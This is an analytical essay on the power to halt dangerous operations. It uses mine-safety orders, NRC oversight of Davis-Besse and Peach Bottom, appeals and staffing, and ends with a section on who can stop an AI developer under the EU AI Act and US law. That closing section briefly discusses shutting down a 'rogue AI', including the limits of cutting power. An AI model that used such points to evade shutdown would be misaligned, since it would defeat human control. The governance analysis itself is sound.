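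If the lining had burst, the plant would have depended on its emergency cooling system, which might not have worked. At a hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2003), Senator George Voinovich of Ohio quoted a press report in which a FirstEnergy engineer said the system "would not have worked as it's designed to work". The reactor stayed off for two years. The NRC later fined the company more than $5 million, a record for the agency, over the violations that led to the corrosion.

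### How much the owner's costs counted

Arora's *Davis-Besse* (2013), an engineer's message to the NRC, reprints the December 2002 report of the agency's inspector general, Hubert Bell. FirstEnergy's managers told Bell's investigators they had argued to senior officials that autumn that an extra shutdown a few months before a scheduled one would be expensive and might affect the winter electricity supply in north-western Ohio. They had also said that specialist crews were hard to book and that workers would receive more radiation than if they did the job during refuelling. The radiation point was a genuine safety argument, and the others weren't frivolous.

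Bell found that the decision to let the reactor run past 31 December was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. He noted that this fitted one of the agency's goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on owners. He also found that the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would shut a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance of safety should have been enough. Collins had told investigators that he never intended to issue the order because he lacked a regulatory basis for it. None of Bell's five findings concerned political pressure.

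The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied for all five commissioners in January 2003, in a letter included in the NRC's *Notice to Editors* (2003). He called four of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that staff had allowed the delay only after the relevant experts agreed unanimously that it raised no significant safety concern. The bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date, and the inspection had confirmed the staff's predictions about the cracks. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by the cavity because nobody had known about it. He conceded that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner and made sure they understood the precautions.

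Meserve was right about the cavity, which shows that the reactor was in danger but not that the staff misjudged what they knew. His claim of unanimity is weaker, because Long was in the room and disputed it. Long had agreed that a nozzle was unlikely to be ejected by mid-February, which is a narrower claim than that there was no significant safety concern.

The NRC's reasoning also had problems unrelated to the cavity. Staff had justified the delay by calculating that 47 more days of operation would add an acceptable amount of risk. Long pointed out that the same calculation, applied to the 150 days since the bulletin, would have ruled out waiting even until 31 December. He also objected that, by his arithmetic, two reactors a year could eject a nozzle without breaching the standard the staff had used, because the added risk of core damage would still look small when averaged over all 69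 reactors of this type.

GAO's consultants also doubted the risk estimate, and GAO found that even this estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepts. The NRC had not clearly documented the basis for its decision, so GAO could not tell whether the plant had since met the safety criteria that Collins's draft said it failed. The NRC also took more than a year to give its reasons. The NRC (2004) disputed GAO's account of the risk figures and objected that it had to rely on owners for complete and accurate information.

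Cost probably influenced the decision through the deadline, though the record doesn't show that anyone knowingly traded safety for money. The staff had chosen 31 December partly to give owners time to fit the inspection into their schedules, and they had no scientific reason for the date. When FirstEnergy pushed back, the staff couldn't explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. With a deadline that looked arbitrary, each short extension would seem reasonable.

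### If the resident could have stopped the reactor

At Peach Bottom, stop-work power would have made little difference before 24 March 1987, because the resident inspectors hadn't found the problem. With that power, the inspector who saw an operator with closed eyes in 1985 could have ordered a shutdown. But a sleeping operator is easy to wake, so the sighting would not have met the mining test of a danger that could do harm before anyone can correct it. Asking a crew suspected of dozing to start a complicated shutdown at three in the morning would also have been odd when the inspector could keep them awake and send for replacements.

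Once the tip came in, a resident inspector could have stopped the reactor that night, a week sooner, but on an unchecked allegation. If the allegation had been false, the owner would have had good reason to complain. It was better to put inspectors in the control room and spend the weekend on interviews, which took people and authority that a resident doesn't have.

During Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown in 2000, the resident inspector saw a picture, which GAO later reprinted, of rust and boric acid on the reactor's lid. Residents also knew that boric acid was clogging the plant's air monitors. They did not realise what these signs could mean and did not fully report them. The NRC also inspected the plant less often because it rated the company a good performer. Bell (2004), in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, noted that the NRC's own staff had come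 to describe the agency's conduct during that shutdown as an institutional failure.

The reactor was already off when the resident saw the picture, so the useful power would have been to forbid a restart until someone had cleaned and examined the lid. A resident who didn't recognise the hazard would not have used that power. An inspector who could refuse a restart might have asked harder questions about the rust, but the record contains no evidence on this. NRC officials told GAO that even a full report would have led to action only if the agency had judged the signs significant, so escalation might also have failed in 2000.

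By the autumn of 2001 the people who wanted to stop the reactor were reviewers at headquarters. They knew about the cracks at other plants, which a resident inspector could not have discovered by walking around Davis-Besse. So the case supports the worry that a sound finding can lose force as it goes up to senior managers, but it doesn't support giving the power to the inspector on site. To protect the finding, the NRC would have had to give reviewers like Long the power to order a shutdown, or make their managers explain in writing why they were overruling them.

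### Proof that only a shutdown can supply

The NRC imposed a far heavier loss on Peach Bottom's owner than a December inspection would have imposed on FirstEnergy, so officials' concern for the owner's costs doesn't fully explain the difference between the two cases. The available evidence probably mattered too. Interviews could establish that Peach Bottom's operators had been sleeping on duty while the reactor ran, but nobody could examine the nozzles at Davis-Besse without turning the reactor off.

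Long argued that this should have changed the legal test. His managers presumed that the plant was obeying its licence until someone identified an actual leak. He wrote that this presumption is fair if the agency wants to punish an owner, but an order to inspect is only a way to get information, so requiring that information first is circular. He would have let the agency act on what it knew from similar plants. Managers could reply that every reactor resembles some other reactor with a fault, so the rule needs a limit. But all six of Davis-Besse's sister reactors had leaks, so any sensible limit would easily have allowed the agency to act there.

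These two cases show that escalation can produce a drastic order within a week and can also turn a warning from technical staff into permission to continue, but they don't show how often either happens. The Peach Bottom order was the NRC's only shutdown order of its kind in that period, and people remember Davis-Besse because of the cavity in its reactor lid. If the lid had been sound, the 47 extra days would look as harmless as the 19 that the NRC gave the other plant. Neither record includes the times when a phone call from the regional office persuaded an owner to stop.

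It is also unclear how quickly the cavity at Davis-Besse formed. GAO thought the corrosion had probably taken several years. According to the NRC, an analysis that FirstEnergy commissioned for an insurance dispute concluded that the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. The company had a financial interest in the question, so its figure deserves some suspicion. But if it is even roughly right, much of the cavity could have formed during the extension, and the officials who granted it were wrong to think they knew how fast the danger was growing.

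## When the inspector is wrong: review, cost and due process

If inspectors must refer a decision to senior officials, those officials can catch a mistake before it costs anyone money. Under the Mine Act, an inspector can clear a mine alone, and the operator has to obey the order first and contest it later. Inspectors will sometimes clear a mine without good reason. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much a mistaken order costs and how soon somebody can undo it.

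### Challenging an order that stays in force

An operator challenges an order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), where a judge holds a hearing and rules. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the ruling, and can then go to a federal appeals court. The U.S. Code requires the commission to offer the hearing "forthwith" and do whatever is necessary to speed up the case. But neither the commission nor a court may suspend an imminent danger order in the meantime, so only MSHA can lift or narrow it before a ruling.

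In most disputes a court can freeze a government order while it works out who is right. The bar on doing so makes sense for explosive gas, because a judge would have to decide within hours, on very little evidence, whether to send miners back in. It makes less sense when the danger comes from the design of a machine and the order may last for months.

The bar doesn't cover accident orders. The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled on this in 2011, in a case Performance Coal brought over the order controlling the Upper Big Branch mine after the explosion. According to a summary on Midpage, MSHA had added restrictions on photographs, dust samples and destructive testing, and the court held that the company could ask for temporary relief.

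### Reasonable, even if mistaken

The judge has to decide whether the inspector abused his or her discretion in issuing an imminent danger order. The order stands if the Labor Department shows that the inspector reasonably concluded, from what he or she knew or could reasonably have found out, that the danger was imminent. An inspector who was wrong about the danger can therefore still have issued a valid order. If the conclusion was unreasonable, issuing the order was an abuse of discretion, even if the inspector made an honest mistake.

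The difference decided a case about a scraper, a large earth-moving vehicle, at a Californian gravel mine. FMSHRC's *Secretary of Labor v. Knife River Construction* describes how inspector Bryan Chaix asked the driver in May 2013 to show that the brakes would hold on a steep slope with a 70,000-pound load. They didn't, and the driver continued towards a waste dump with more slopes and an unfinished embankment. Chaix ordered the scraper out of service and also cited the company for the brakes.

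At the hearing, the driver testified that he could have kept control by using the engine to slow down. The judge believed him and ruled that the brake violation was not reasonably likely to cause a serious injury, but upheld the imminent danger order. Three of the five commissioners found the two rulings compatible, because the judge had to assess the violation on all the evidence but the order only on what a reasonable inspector would have thought at the time.

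The two dissenters pointed out that the scraper was moving at about two miles an hour, with nobody in its path, and that the driver could have stopped it by lowering the cutting blade. They also asked why Chaix let it drive away after it stopped at the bottom of the slope. That is a fair question, but the company's representatives had no radios with them and couldn't reach the driver. If Chaix made a mistake, it did little harm, because a mechanic came out and fixed the brakes on site.

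Evidence gathered after an order can help the inspector. In the earlier of the two Alabama roof cavity cases, the detector read 5.6% methane, and a sample from the cavity later showed 9.11%. The company wanted the judge to exclude the sample result, but Nakamura and his colleagues agreed with the judge that it supported the inspector's account.

An operator can't defeat an order just by pulling people out before the inspector writes it. In the Fourth Circuit's *Eastern Associated Coal Corp. v. Interior Board of Mine Operations Appeals* (1974), a West Virginia company had withdrawn miners from a passage with loose roof bolts and argued that the danger had gone. The judges considered what could reasonably be expected to happen if normal mining continued, and upheld the order.

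### Fifteen months to win a case

The Utah Power & Light order, on the two diesel scoops with large blind spots, is the best-known example of an order that was overturned. The history in the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission's decision shows that nobody had to make a snap judgement. In April 1990 a scoop hit an empty parked pickup truck. The president of the union local wrote to the company in May, the company began making changes, and the miners asked MSHA to inspect. An inspector came on 22 May, found that the company had fixed the problems or was working on them, and issued nothing.

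MSHA's district manager then sent another inspector, Jerry Lemon, to take a "second look". On 12 July Lemon had a miner walk beside a scoop, four feet from its blind side, and the driver lost sight of the miner for about 24 feet. Lemon ordered both scoops out of the mine.

A judge heard the case a week later and upheld the order in August. He thought it was enough that the scoops could seriously hurt someone at any time in the future. The commissioners required an impending danger and faulted Lemon's tests for ignoring how miners actually used the scoops. The company had fitted brighter lights, put flashing lights on pickups and told the pickup drivers to give way. The scoops had been in about 15 accidents in five years, all before the new rules, and none had caused a miner to miss work.

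The company won on 31 October 1991, more than 15 months after the order, but by then the victory had little practical value. MSHA had let the scoops back in on 7 September 1990, after the company modified them. The company had lost two machines for eight weeks and altered them to satisfy an order that Lemon should not have issued. The alterations may well have made the scoops safer, and the commissioners noted that Lemon could have demanded safeguards through a slower procedure for transport hazards. But the bar on temporary relief does real harm in cases like this, because a judge could have let the scoops run under the new rules for a few weeks without sending anyone into explosive gas.

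In the Utah case, the first inspector to look into the complaint saw no need to stop anything. The mistaken order came from the same complaint, after a senior official decided to look again, so the case doesn't show that a lone inspector is especially prone to error.

### A report of carbon monoxide

A harder case began on 24 February 2018, when a miner at an underground coal mine in Macedonia, Illinois, became dizzy and later had chest pains and trouble breathing. That evening a hospital doctor reported carbon monoxide poisoning and recommended shutting the mine. The message reached MSHA through the police and a telephone hotline. *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC*, FMSHRC's August 2020 decision, describes what followed.

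A supervisor in MSHA's local office called a manager at the mine, who said that he had worked in the same area and that his gas detector had shown nothing unusual. The supervisor sent an inspector, Brandon Naas, who arrived at 10:43 p.m. and twelve minutes later issued an accident order that stopped work in the area. Naas then checked the mine's detector records, went underground and tested the air. He found no elevated carbon monoxide, and by 1:25 a.m. he had allowed mining to resume.

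Naas's initial response was a good example of on-the-spot power. Naas acted on a doctor's warning, checked it and let people back to work after about two and a half hours. But MSHA then took a diesel air compressor out of service because it was the only thing near the sick miner that he didn't usually work with. The agency rejected the company's plan for using the compressor safely and kept it out of service until 4 April, almost three weeks after the company filed a challenge.

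Nobody found a source of carbon monoxide. The miner's blood showed a carbon monoxide level of 4.8%, and a toxicologist testified that symptoms begin above 15%. The level also rose during his hospital stay, which suggested another cause, such as smoking. Neither the doctor nor the miner testified.

The judge upheld the order because MSHA had reasonably relied on the report it received. The commissioners struck the order down, three to two. The law lets an inspector issue this kind of order "in the event of any accident", and the majority held that a reasonable belief in an accident isn't enough if none happened. One dissenter thought the case was moot because MSHA had already ended the order. The other would have upheld it as a proper use of the inspector's discretion.

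The majority saw "no chilling effect" on inspectors because they keep writing citations after the commission throws some out. That is weak evidence, because a citation ordinarily lets work continue, so inspectors can more easily risk getting one wrong. The majority was more convincing in saying that MSHA should cancel an order quickly once it learns that the reason for it was mistaken.

The commission's ruling lasted ten months, until the D.C. Circuit's *Secretary of Labor v. M-Class Mining, LLC* (2021) held in June that the case was moot and threw out both the ruling and MSHA's order. The court did not say whether an accident order should stand when the inspector was reasonable but wrong.

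### The British answer

The UK Supreme Court answered a similar question about British prohibition notices in 2018. In April 2013 inspectors visited a Chevron installation in the North Sea, concluded that corrosion had made the stairways and platforms leading to its helicopter deck unsafe, and served a notice. Chevron later had the metalwork tested onshore, where it passed the British standard for strength, and an employment tribunal cancelled the notice.

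The inspector appealed, arguing that the tribunal should have considered only what he knew or ought to have known when he served the notice. The English Court of Appeal had taken that view in another case in 2015, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Ltd*. The tribunal must still ask whether there was a risk on the day of the notice, but it can use evidence that came to light afterwards. The judges reasoned that the appeal is against the notice, so cancelling it need not imply any criticism of the inspector. They also said that allowing later evidence would not make the power less effective, since a notice can take effect immediately, whatever a tribunal decides months later.

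This seems the better rule for an operator's record, and it does little harm to safety as long as work stays stopped during the dispute. It is less clearly right if inspectors take a cancelled notice as a rebuke, whatever the judges say.

A country can combine a strict or lenient test with a strict or lenient rule on suspending the halt:

| Halt | Who outside the inspecting agency can suspend it during a challenge | What the reviewer asks |
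|---|---|---|
| Mine Act, imminent danger order | Nobody | Did the inspector reasonably conclude, from what was known or available, that the danger was imminent? |
| Mine Act, accident order | The review commission | Unsettled since the 2021 ruling |
| UK prohibition notice | The employment tribunal | Was there a risk when the inspector served the notice, on all the evidence now available? |
| NRC immediately effective order | Nobody outside the agency, but its hearing officers can lift the immediate effect if the order rests on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations or error | Should the order stand? |

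The imminent danger order is the hardest of these for an operator to resist, both during the dispute and at the end of it.

### How many orders turn out to be wrong

There seems to be no published count of how many imminent danger orders operators contest each year, or how many the commission and its judges strike down. MSHA's *107(a) Orders Data Set* lists these orders back to January 2000 but leaves out any that were later vacated, so it can't be used to count officially recognised mistakes.

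The number of orders that survive is easier to find, at least outside coal. Hrica, Eiter and colleagues, in *Analysis of Fall-Related Imminent Danger Orders in the Metal/Nonmetal Mining Sector*, counted 1,999 orders at metal and nonmetal mines from 2010 to 2017, or about 250 a year. For comparison, MSHA issued 94,352 citations and orders of all kinds, at all mines, in fiscal year 2024. About half of the 1,999 concerned falls, and in 83% of those the worker had skipped one safety step, usually putting on a harness. Few operators are likely to spend money contesting an order that ended when the worker put on a harness.

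The cases that reach the commissioners are therefore a poor guide to how often inspectors err. The Illinois mine received 14 accident orders in 2018 and 10 in 2019, and the appeals court noted that the company had identified no other order in which it disputed that an accident had happened. This is slight evidence that mistaken accident orders are rare, but a company may put up with a mistaken order that lasts an afternoon.

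### Who pays for a halt

The operator bears nearly all the cost. The Mine Act doesn't compensate it for lost production, even if it wins its challenge, and the loss depends mostly on how long the halt lasts. McDonald's order in the Alabama mine lasted less than 20 minutes and the Illinois one stopped mining for a couple of hours, while the Utah scoops stood idle for eight weeks. At a reactor, even a short mistaken shutdown would be expensive. A large reactor generates around 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth almost $1 million at $40 per megawatt-hour, and can't always restart the same day.

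Section 111 of the Mine Act also requires the operator to pay the miners it sends home, even if the commission later cancels the order. Suppose an order idles 20 miners two hours into an eight-hour shift and lasts into the next shift. The operator owes the first crew six hours' pay each, or 120 hours in total, and a second crew of 20 up to four hours each, or 80 in total.

If the order closed the mine because the operator broke a safety standard, the miners can claim up to a week's lost pay, but only after the operator has had the chance to argue its case at a hearing and the order is final. The parties may dispute whether a violation caused the closure, because an imminent danger order doesn't have to name one. In a 1986 case, the commission let miners rely on a link between the order and separate citations.

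Imminent danger orders also impose a disclosure burden on mine operators' parent companies if they report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a financial reform law, requires these companies to tell investors about mine safety, and the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) put the requirement into the agency's rules. Periodic reports must give the number of imminent danger orders at each mine. A company that receives one must also file a Form 8-K, a public notice of significant events, normally within four business days.

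This disclosure rule applies regardless of how serious the halt was. An order to one driver standing on a truck without a harness requires the same form as an order that clears a coal mine. A law firm's article on Mondaq reported the SEC's position that companies must disclose violations even if they are later reduced or vacated. A mistaken order can therefore disappear from MSHA's data but stay in the company's filings. Investors may not care, though, and may learn to ignore forms about orders as narrow as the one to the driver.

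### Why the hearing can come later

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking property without due process of law, which ordinarily means a hearing first. The leading case on emergency closures is the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association*. It concerned a 1977 strip-mining law that told federal officials to stop an operation at once if it endangered the public or threatened serious environmental harm. Coal companies and their trade association had challenged the law, and a federal judge in Virginia agreed that the criteria for stopping work were too vague.

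The Supreme Court reversed him. It held that protecting public health and safety can justify acting before a hearing, as long as the law gives officials reasonably specific standards and the owner gets a prompt hearing afterwards. The trial judge had relied on closure orders that officials later overturned. The justices said those errors didn't decide the case, because any regulatory programme makes some and the test was whether the procedure as a whole was fair. By that reasoning, the Utah order doesn't make the Mine Act unconstitutional.

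*Hodel* leaves one doubt about whether the Mine Act's imminent danger orders are fair, because they lack two safeguards that the strip mining law had. That law let an operator ask for temporary relief and required an answer within five days, and a closure order lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing at or near the site. The Mine Act defines danger more narrowly, which helps, and a court would probably accept the lack of these safeguards when the danger is gas or a bad roof. But the longer an order lasts, the more its fairness depends on the hearing the commission must provide.

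### Whether anyone is there to hear the appeal

FMSHRC has five seats. Three commissioners normally make a quorum, but the commission can delegate its powers to a group of three, and then two members of that group are enough to decide appeals. The commission lost its quorum on 30 August 2018, when two terms expired and only two members remained, according to the National Law Review's *Mine Safety Commission Loses Quorum to Decide Cases* (2018). As a result, the commissioners couldn't consider the Labor Department's request that September to rule the Illinois case moot, and the case stalled.

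The commission had three members in June 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission*. In early May 2026 the Trump administration fired one of them, Moshe Marvit, and closed the Pittsburgh office, as Bloomberg Government's *Mine Safety Review Commissioner Cut Alongside Pittsburgh Staff* (2026) reported. Marvit sued, claiming that no president had tried to remove a sitting member before (Northey 2026, *Mine safety official sues Trump for ‘unlawful’ firing*).

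The two remaining members could still decide cases, presumably as a quorum of such a group, and FMSHRC (2026) lists decisions on 20 May and 11 June. But both their terms were due to end in August. Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026) reported that their departure would leave the commission without a quorum, and that lawyers expected longer delays. On 28 August the law firm Fisher Phillips still wrote in *No Quorum, No Problem* (2026) that this "could soon" happen. Unless the Senate confirmed replacements, the commission has probably been unable to decide appeals since the end of August.

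Its judges can still hold hearings without a quorum of commissioners, so an operator still gets a first ruling. That ruling becomes final after 40 days unless the commissioners take up the case, and the loser must then appeal to a federal appeals court. Utah Power & Light lost before the judge and won only because there were commissioners to overrule him.

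## Whether inspectors use the power they hold

An inspector who finds a danger in time and has strong legal power to stop the work can still decide not to use it. He may expect his superiors to undo the order and punish him for it, or he may have come to trust the people whose work he would be stopping.

### The mine that Driscoll Scanlan did not close

On 25 March 1947 coal dust exploded in the Centralia No. 5 mine in southern Illinois and killed 111 of the 142 men underground. Driscoll Scanlan, the state inspector responsible for the mine, had been reporting its dust since 1942.

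The United States Mine Rescue Association's *Centralia No. 5 Mine Explosion* summarises the federal Bureau of Mines' investigation. Miners blasted coal at the end of each shift, and a badly prepared charge probably ignited the coal dust. The explosion spread through all the active rooms, which the company had not treated with rock dust, and died out in the passages it had treated. The coal dust and the blasting methods broke both state law and the federal safety code, which applied because the government was then running the mine.

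According to the Illinois Times, Scanlan pressed for rock dust in letter after letter, though it was slow and expensive to spread. State mining officials and the company's supervisors widely ignored the inspection reports. In March 1946 four officers of the miners' union local wrote to the governor, Dwight Green, begging him "to please save our lives" by making the state mining department enforce the law. After the explosion, which killed three of the four, Green said an investigating committee had told him the complaint "sounds a good deal worse than it really is".

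The journalist John Bartlow Martin investigated the disaster for *Harper's*, which published his article in March 1948 (Boomhower, 2018). According to Martin, Scanlan could have closed the mine himself but didn't because he thought Robert Medill, the head of the state mining department, would fire him and appoint a more pliable inspector. Scanlan also said that when he warned Medill that the dust could kill every man in the mine, Medill replied that they would have to take that chance.

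Scanlan's reasoning is hard to dismiss. If he was right about Medill, closing the mine would have protected the miners for a few days and lost them the one official who was on their side. But closing it would also have forced Medill to overrule him openly, in front of a union that had already gone to the governor. Medill would have found it much harder to reopen a mine that his own inspector had just called deadly than to quietly ignore a report.

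Holding back didn't protect Scanlan either. According to a summary on Schweitzer Online of a book by Robert Hartley and David Kenney, Scanlan's political enemies shifted the blame for the disaster to him and ruined his career.

Centralia is awkward for both sides of the argument about who should hold the power. Scanlan could have stopped work on the spot and didn't, but he also reported his findings to his superiors for about five years, and that failed too. The federal government, which was operating the mine, could also have stopped work. After the explosion, Interior Secretary Julius Krug ordered 518 mines to stay closed for inspection.

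### What a duty to act would have changed

Today's Mine Act would better protect an inspector in Scanlan's position, because it would require him to act and he could tell an angry superior that he had no choice. A superior who wanted the mine running could still send a more compliant inspector to lift the order, but that inspector would have to sign a finding that the dust was no longer dangerous.

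That protection fails if the inspector persuades himself that the danger isn't imminent. The dust at Centralia had been there for years, so an inspector who dreaded a fight could easily have told himself that the next shift would be like the others. Inspectors at Upper Big Branch had the same duty and rarely used the emergency power.

Federal mine inspectors aren't generally timid, and they issue hundreds of imminent danger orders a year. But many of those orders stop one worker for a few minutes, which no company is likely to complain to a governor about. The number of orders is therefore weak evidence of whether an inspector would close a whole mine against the wishes of his own agency.

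Escalation addresses the same fear by requiring a resident inspector only to report a finding, while a senior official takes the criticism for any order. That should make it easier to raise an unwelcome finding. But it also makes responsibility vague, because each of several officials can assume that the decision belongs to the others. The show of hands at Davis-Besse, where the owner's costs influenced the decision, left no one person answerable for the result.

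Inspectors can also face pressure when they report a finding. In the early 1980s the NRC gave supervisors a checklist for judging whether a resident inspector was still objective. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors* reprints it. Most of the checklist is sensible, such as checking whether the resident verifies what the plant's staff say. But it also favors residents who rate an event's significance "in general agreement with regional management's assessment" and who support management's final decisions. A resident who kept insisting that the region had underrated a hazard would have scored badly on both. The checklist did tell supervisors to look for patterns, not single disagreements.

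A 2014 audit by the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that resident inspectors generally got enough support to do their jobs, although they thought the help from headquarters and the regions was sometimes inconsistent.

### How long an inspector can stay at one plant

Familiarity is a bigger worry with a resident inspector than with a mine inspector, who comes and goes. Residents usually live in the communities around their plants, and the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) says they must tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff. The inspection manual defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards the owner, so the NRC also worries about a resident who comes to dislike plant staff.

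The agency's main safeguard is a limit on how long a resident can stay at one site. It has changed the limit repeatedly. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, set out most of the history for the commissioners:

| When | Limit at one site | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To keep residents impartial |
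| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover, when inflation and mortgage rates made moving expensive |
| 1984 | None fixed | GAO's advice that compulsory moves would drive out experienced residents |
| 1988 | 5 years | Impartiality, a fresh look at each plant, and experienced staff for the offices |
| From fiscal 1998 | 7 years, phased in | To save money on moves |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty in filling the posts |

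Money and recruitment explain most of the relaxations. Hanson (2025) voted for the ten-year limit, writing in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* that forcing resident inspectors to move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill. The commissioners' memorandum that September gave the same reason and did not mention objectivity.

The evidence that long stays at one plant make inspectors lenient is thin. GAO reported in 1983 that the NRC had not found objectivity to be a significant problem. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without making them move, and its regulator had identified no potential case of lost objectivity. The NRC had recently caught one inspector who accepted free tickets to a show from a utility employee, but he worked from a regional office.

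GAO also warned that the NRC had only limited ways to test objectivity, which weakens the reassurance. An inspector who takes a bribe may get caught, but one who has gradually stopped asking hard questions writes fewer findings, as an inspector at a well-run plant would. Callan wrote that the five-year limit "appears to have contributed" to objectivity, but offered no measurement to support this.

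The drawbacks of moving inspectors are easier to see. Residents told GAO that they needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a new plant. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns in the isolated faults they had noted at first, which led them to deeper problems. When the NRC began posting its regional inspectors to plants, the yearly loss of reactor inspectors rose from 3.5% to 17%, mostly among people who had been told to move or expected to be told. In November 1997 residents had been at their current plants for an average of only 1.36 years, so many were still getting to know their plant. That year 39 people left the resident programme, more than a fifth of the total.

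Ten years seems a defensible limit, since a resident on a three-year tour might spend half of it learning the plant. But the NRC loosened other safeguards at about the same time. In 2024 it began to allow several tours at the same plant, even back to back, while another chapter of its manual still set a seven-year maximum. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) looked into a complaint about an inspector who had served at one plant, worked for several years on matters involving its owner, and then become a resident inspector at the owner's neighboring plant. It found that the posting broke no policy, but that the guidance was inconsistent and could make the agency look compromised.

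A cheaper safeguard is to send residents elsewhere for short periods. GAO suggested occasional two-week postings in 1983, and most of the 21 residents it interviewed liked the idea. One pointed out that it is hard to judge whether a plant is clean without seeing others. The NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), which covers residents at certain nuclear fuel factories, now requires at least a week a year at another site. The agency also tracks whether reactor residents get such varied experience, and it missed its target badly in 2025. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, blamed that autumn's government shutdown and expected a recovery in 2026.

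### How many inspectors are left

Inspectors have to be on site to order an immediate stop, and escalation needs staff to take the call. The NRC has been losing staff quickly. An executive order of May 2025 told it to reorganise and cut its workforce, though it allowed for growth in areas such as licensing new reactors, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, put the net loss from July 2024 to June 2026 at about 500 people, or roughly one in six, mostly through voluntary retirement.

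The decline may be slowing. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* lists 357 departures and 72 hires in the nine months to June 2026, but in the last three of those months there were 68 departures and 55 hires.

These totals cover the whole agency, and the NRC has tried to protect its resident inspector posts. Its staffing rule implies a little over a hundred of them at the fifty-odd US plant sites. In the mid-1990s it had around 170 to 175 residents, because there were more plants and it added residents where an owner performed badly. During a hiring freeze in 2025, the NRC advertised few vacancies, but they included a senior resident's job. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffed that year, an improvement on earlier years.

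The larger change is in the support that residents get. The 38% cut in baseline inspection hours shrinks many visits by regional specialists. The NRC wants residents to take over some of the specialists' work, with extra training where they need it. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, inspectors will also work remotely when documents and interviews are enough. The agency justifies the changes by citing the industry's improved record since 2000 and the few findings some inspections produced. That is a reasonable argument for cutting routine checks, but Davis-Besse also received fewer inspections because of a good rating.

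The reorganisation that the NRC finished on 15 June 2026 also changed who answers a resident inspector's call. A new inspection office now oversees the regions, and its web page has listed an acting director and an acting administrator for the south-eastern region. A team within the office now schedules inspections nationwide, which should help the office send specialists where they are most needed. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September questioned whether the NRC had adequately evaluated the combined effect of all its changes on safety and independent oversight.

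MSHA's difficulty is different because the Mine Act fixes how often it must inspect each mine. If the agency loses inspectors, those who remain have to hurry or skip parts of a mine, as they did at Upper Big Branch. In early 2025 the Trump administration listed more than 30 MSHA offices for closure, and the agency reportedly withdrew job offers to about 90 new inspectors. Closing the offices would have given many inspectors longer drives to the mines and less time underground. The Labor Department said in May 2025 that it had dropped plans to end the leases on 34 offices.

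Staff cuts weaken the two arrangements in different ways. A mine inspector working alone can issue an order with little help from colleagues, so the main loss is that more dangers go unseen because no inspector is there. A resident inspector can still see the plant every day, but the case for sending findings upward depends on specialists having time to examine them. If the NRC keeps its residents and loses the specialists, more findings will reach managers supported only by the resident's account.

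## Who can halt an AI developer now, and what is proposed

No regulator oversees AI companies the way MSHA oversees mines or the NRC oversees nuclear plants. The companies don't need a licence to train a model, and no American agency keeps resident inspectors in their offices. A company's own managers can stop a training run or withdraw a product at any time. An outsider would need legal power to force them to stop, and in most places that power either doesn't exist or is new and untried.

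### What governments can do today

The European Union has the clearest power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, appoint outside experts to do so, and ask for access to it, including its source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can "request" that the company reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

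The Commission's process is closer to the nuclear arrangement than to the mine inspector's order. The company ordinarily gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, though the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. The two sides may also hold a "structured dialogue" under the Act. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. The NRC's confirmatory action letters serve a similar purpose, though they are not orders.

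The Act's main limitation is that it excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A company that is still training a model, or uses it only internally, can argue that the Commission has no authority over it yet. The Commission could answer that the Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to reduce risks that stem from developing them. But restricting, withdrawing and recalling are measures for products on sale, so it isn't obvious that the Commission could use Article 93 to stop a training run.

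The United States has no statute written to let an official stop a dangerous AI system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the crudest method, cutting off the electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could do this both quickly and lawfully. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court, roughly as OSHA must when an employer refuses. Even a court order might fail, because officials might not know which data centre was running the system. Data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events also kept running on backup power.

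Despite this, the federal government does seem to stop some releases. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law. The blueprint described the Trump administration as "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". (Frontier models are the most capable ones.) The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models the same month, but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

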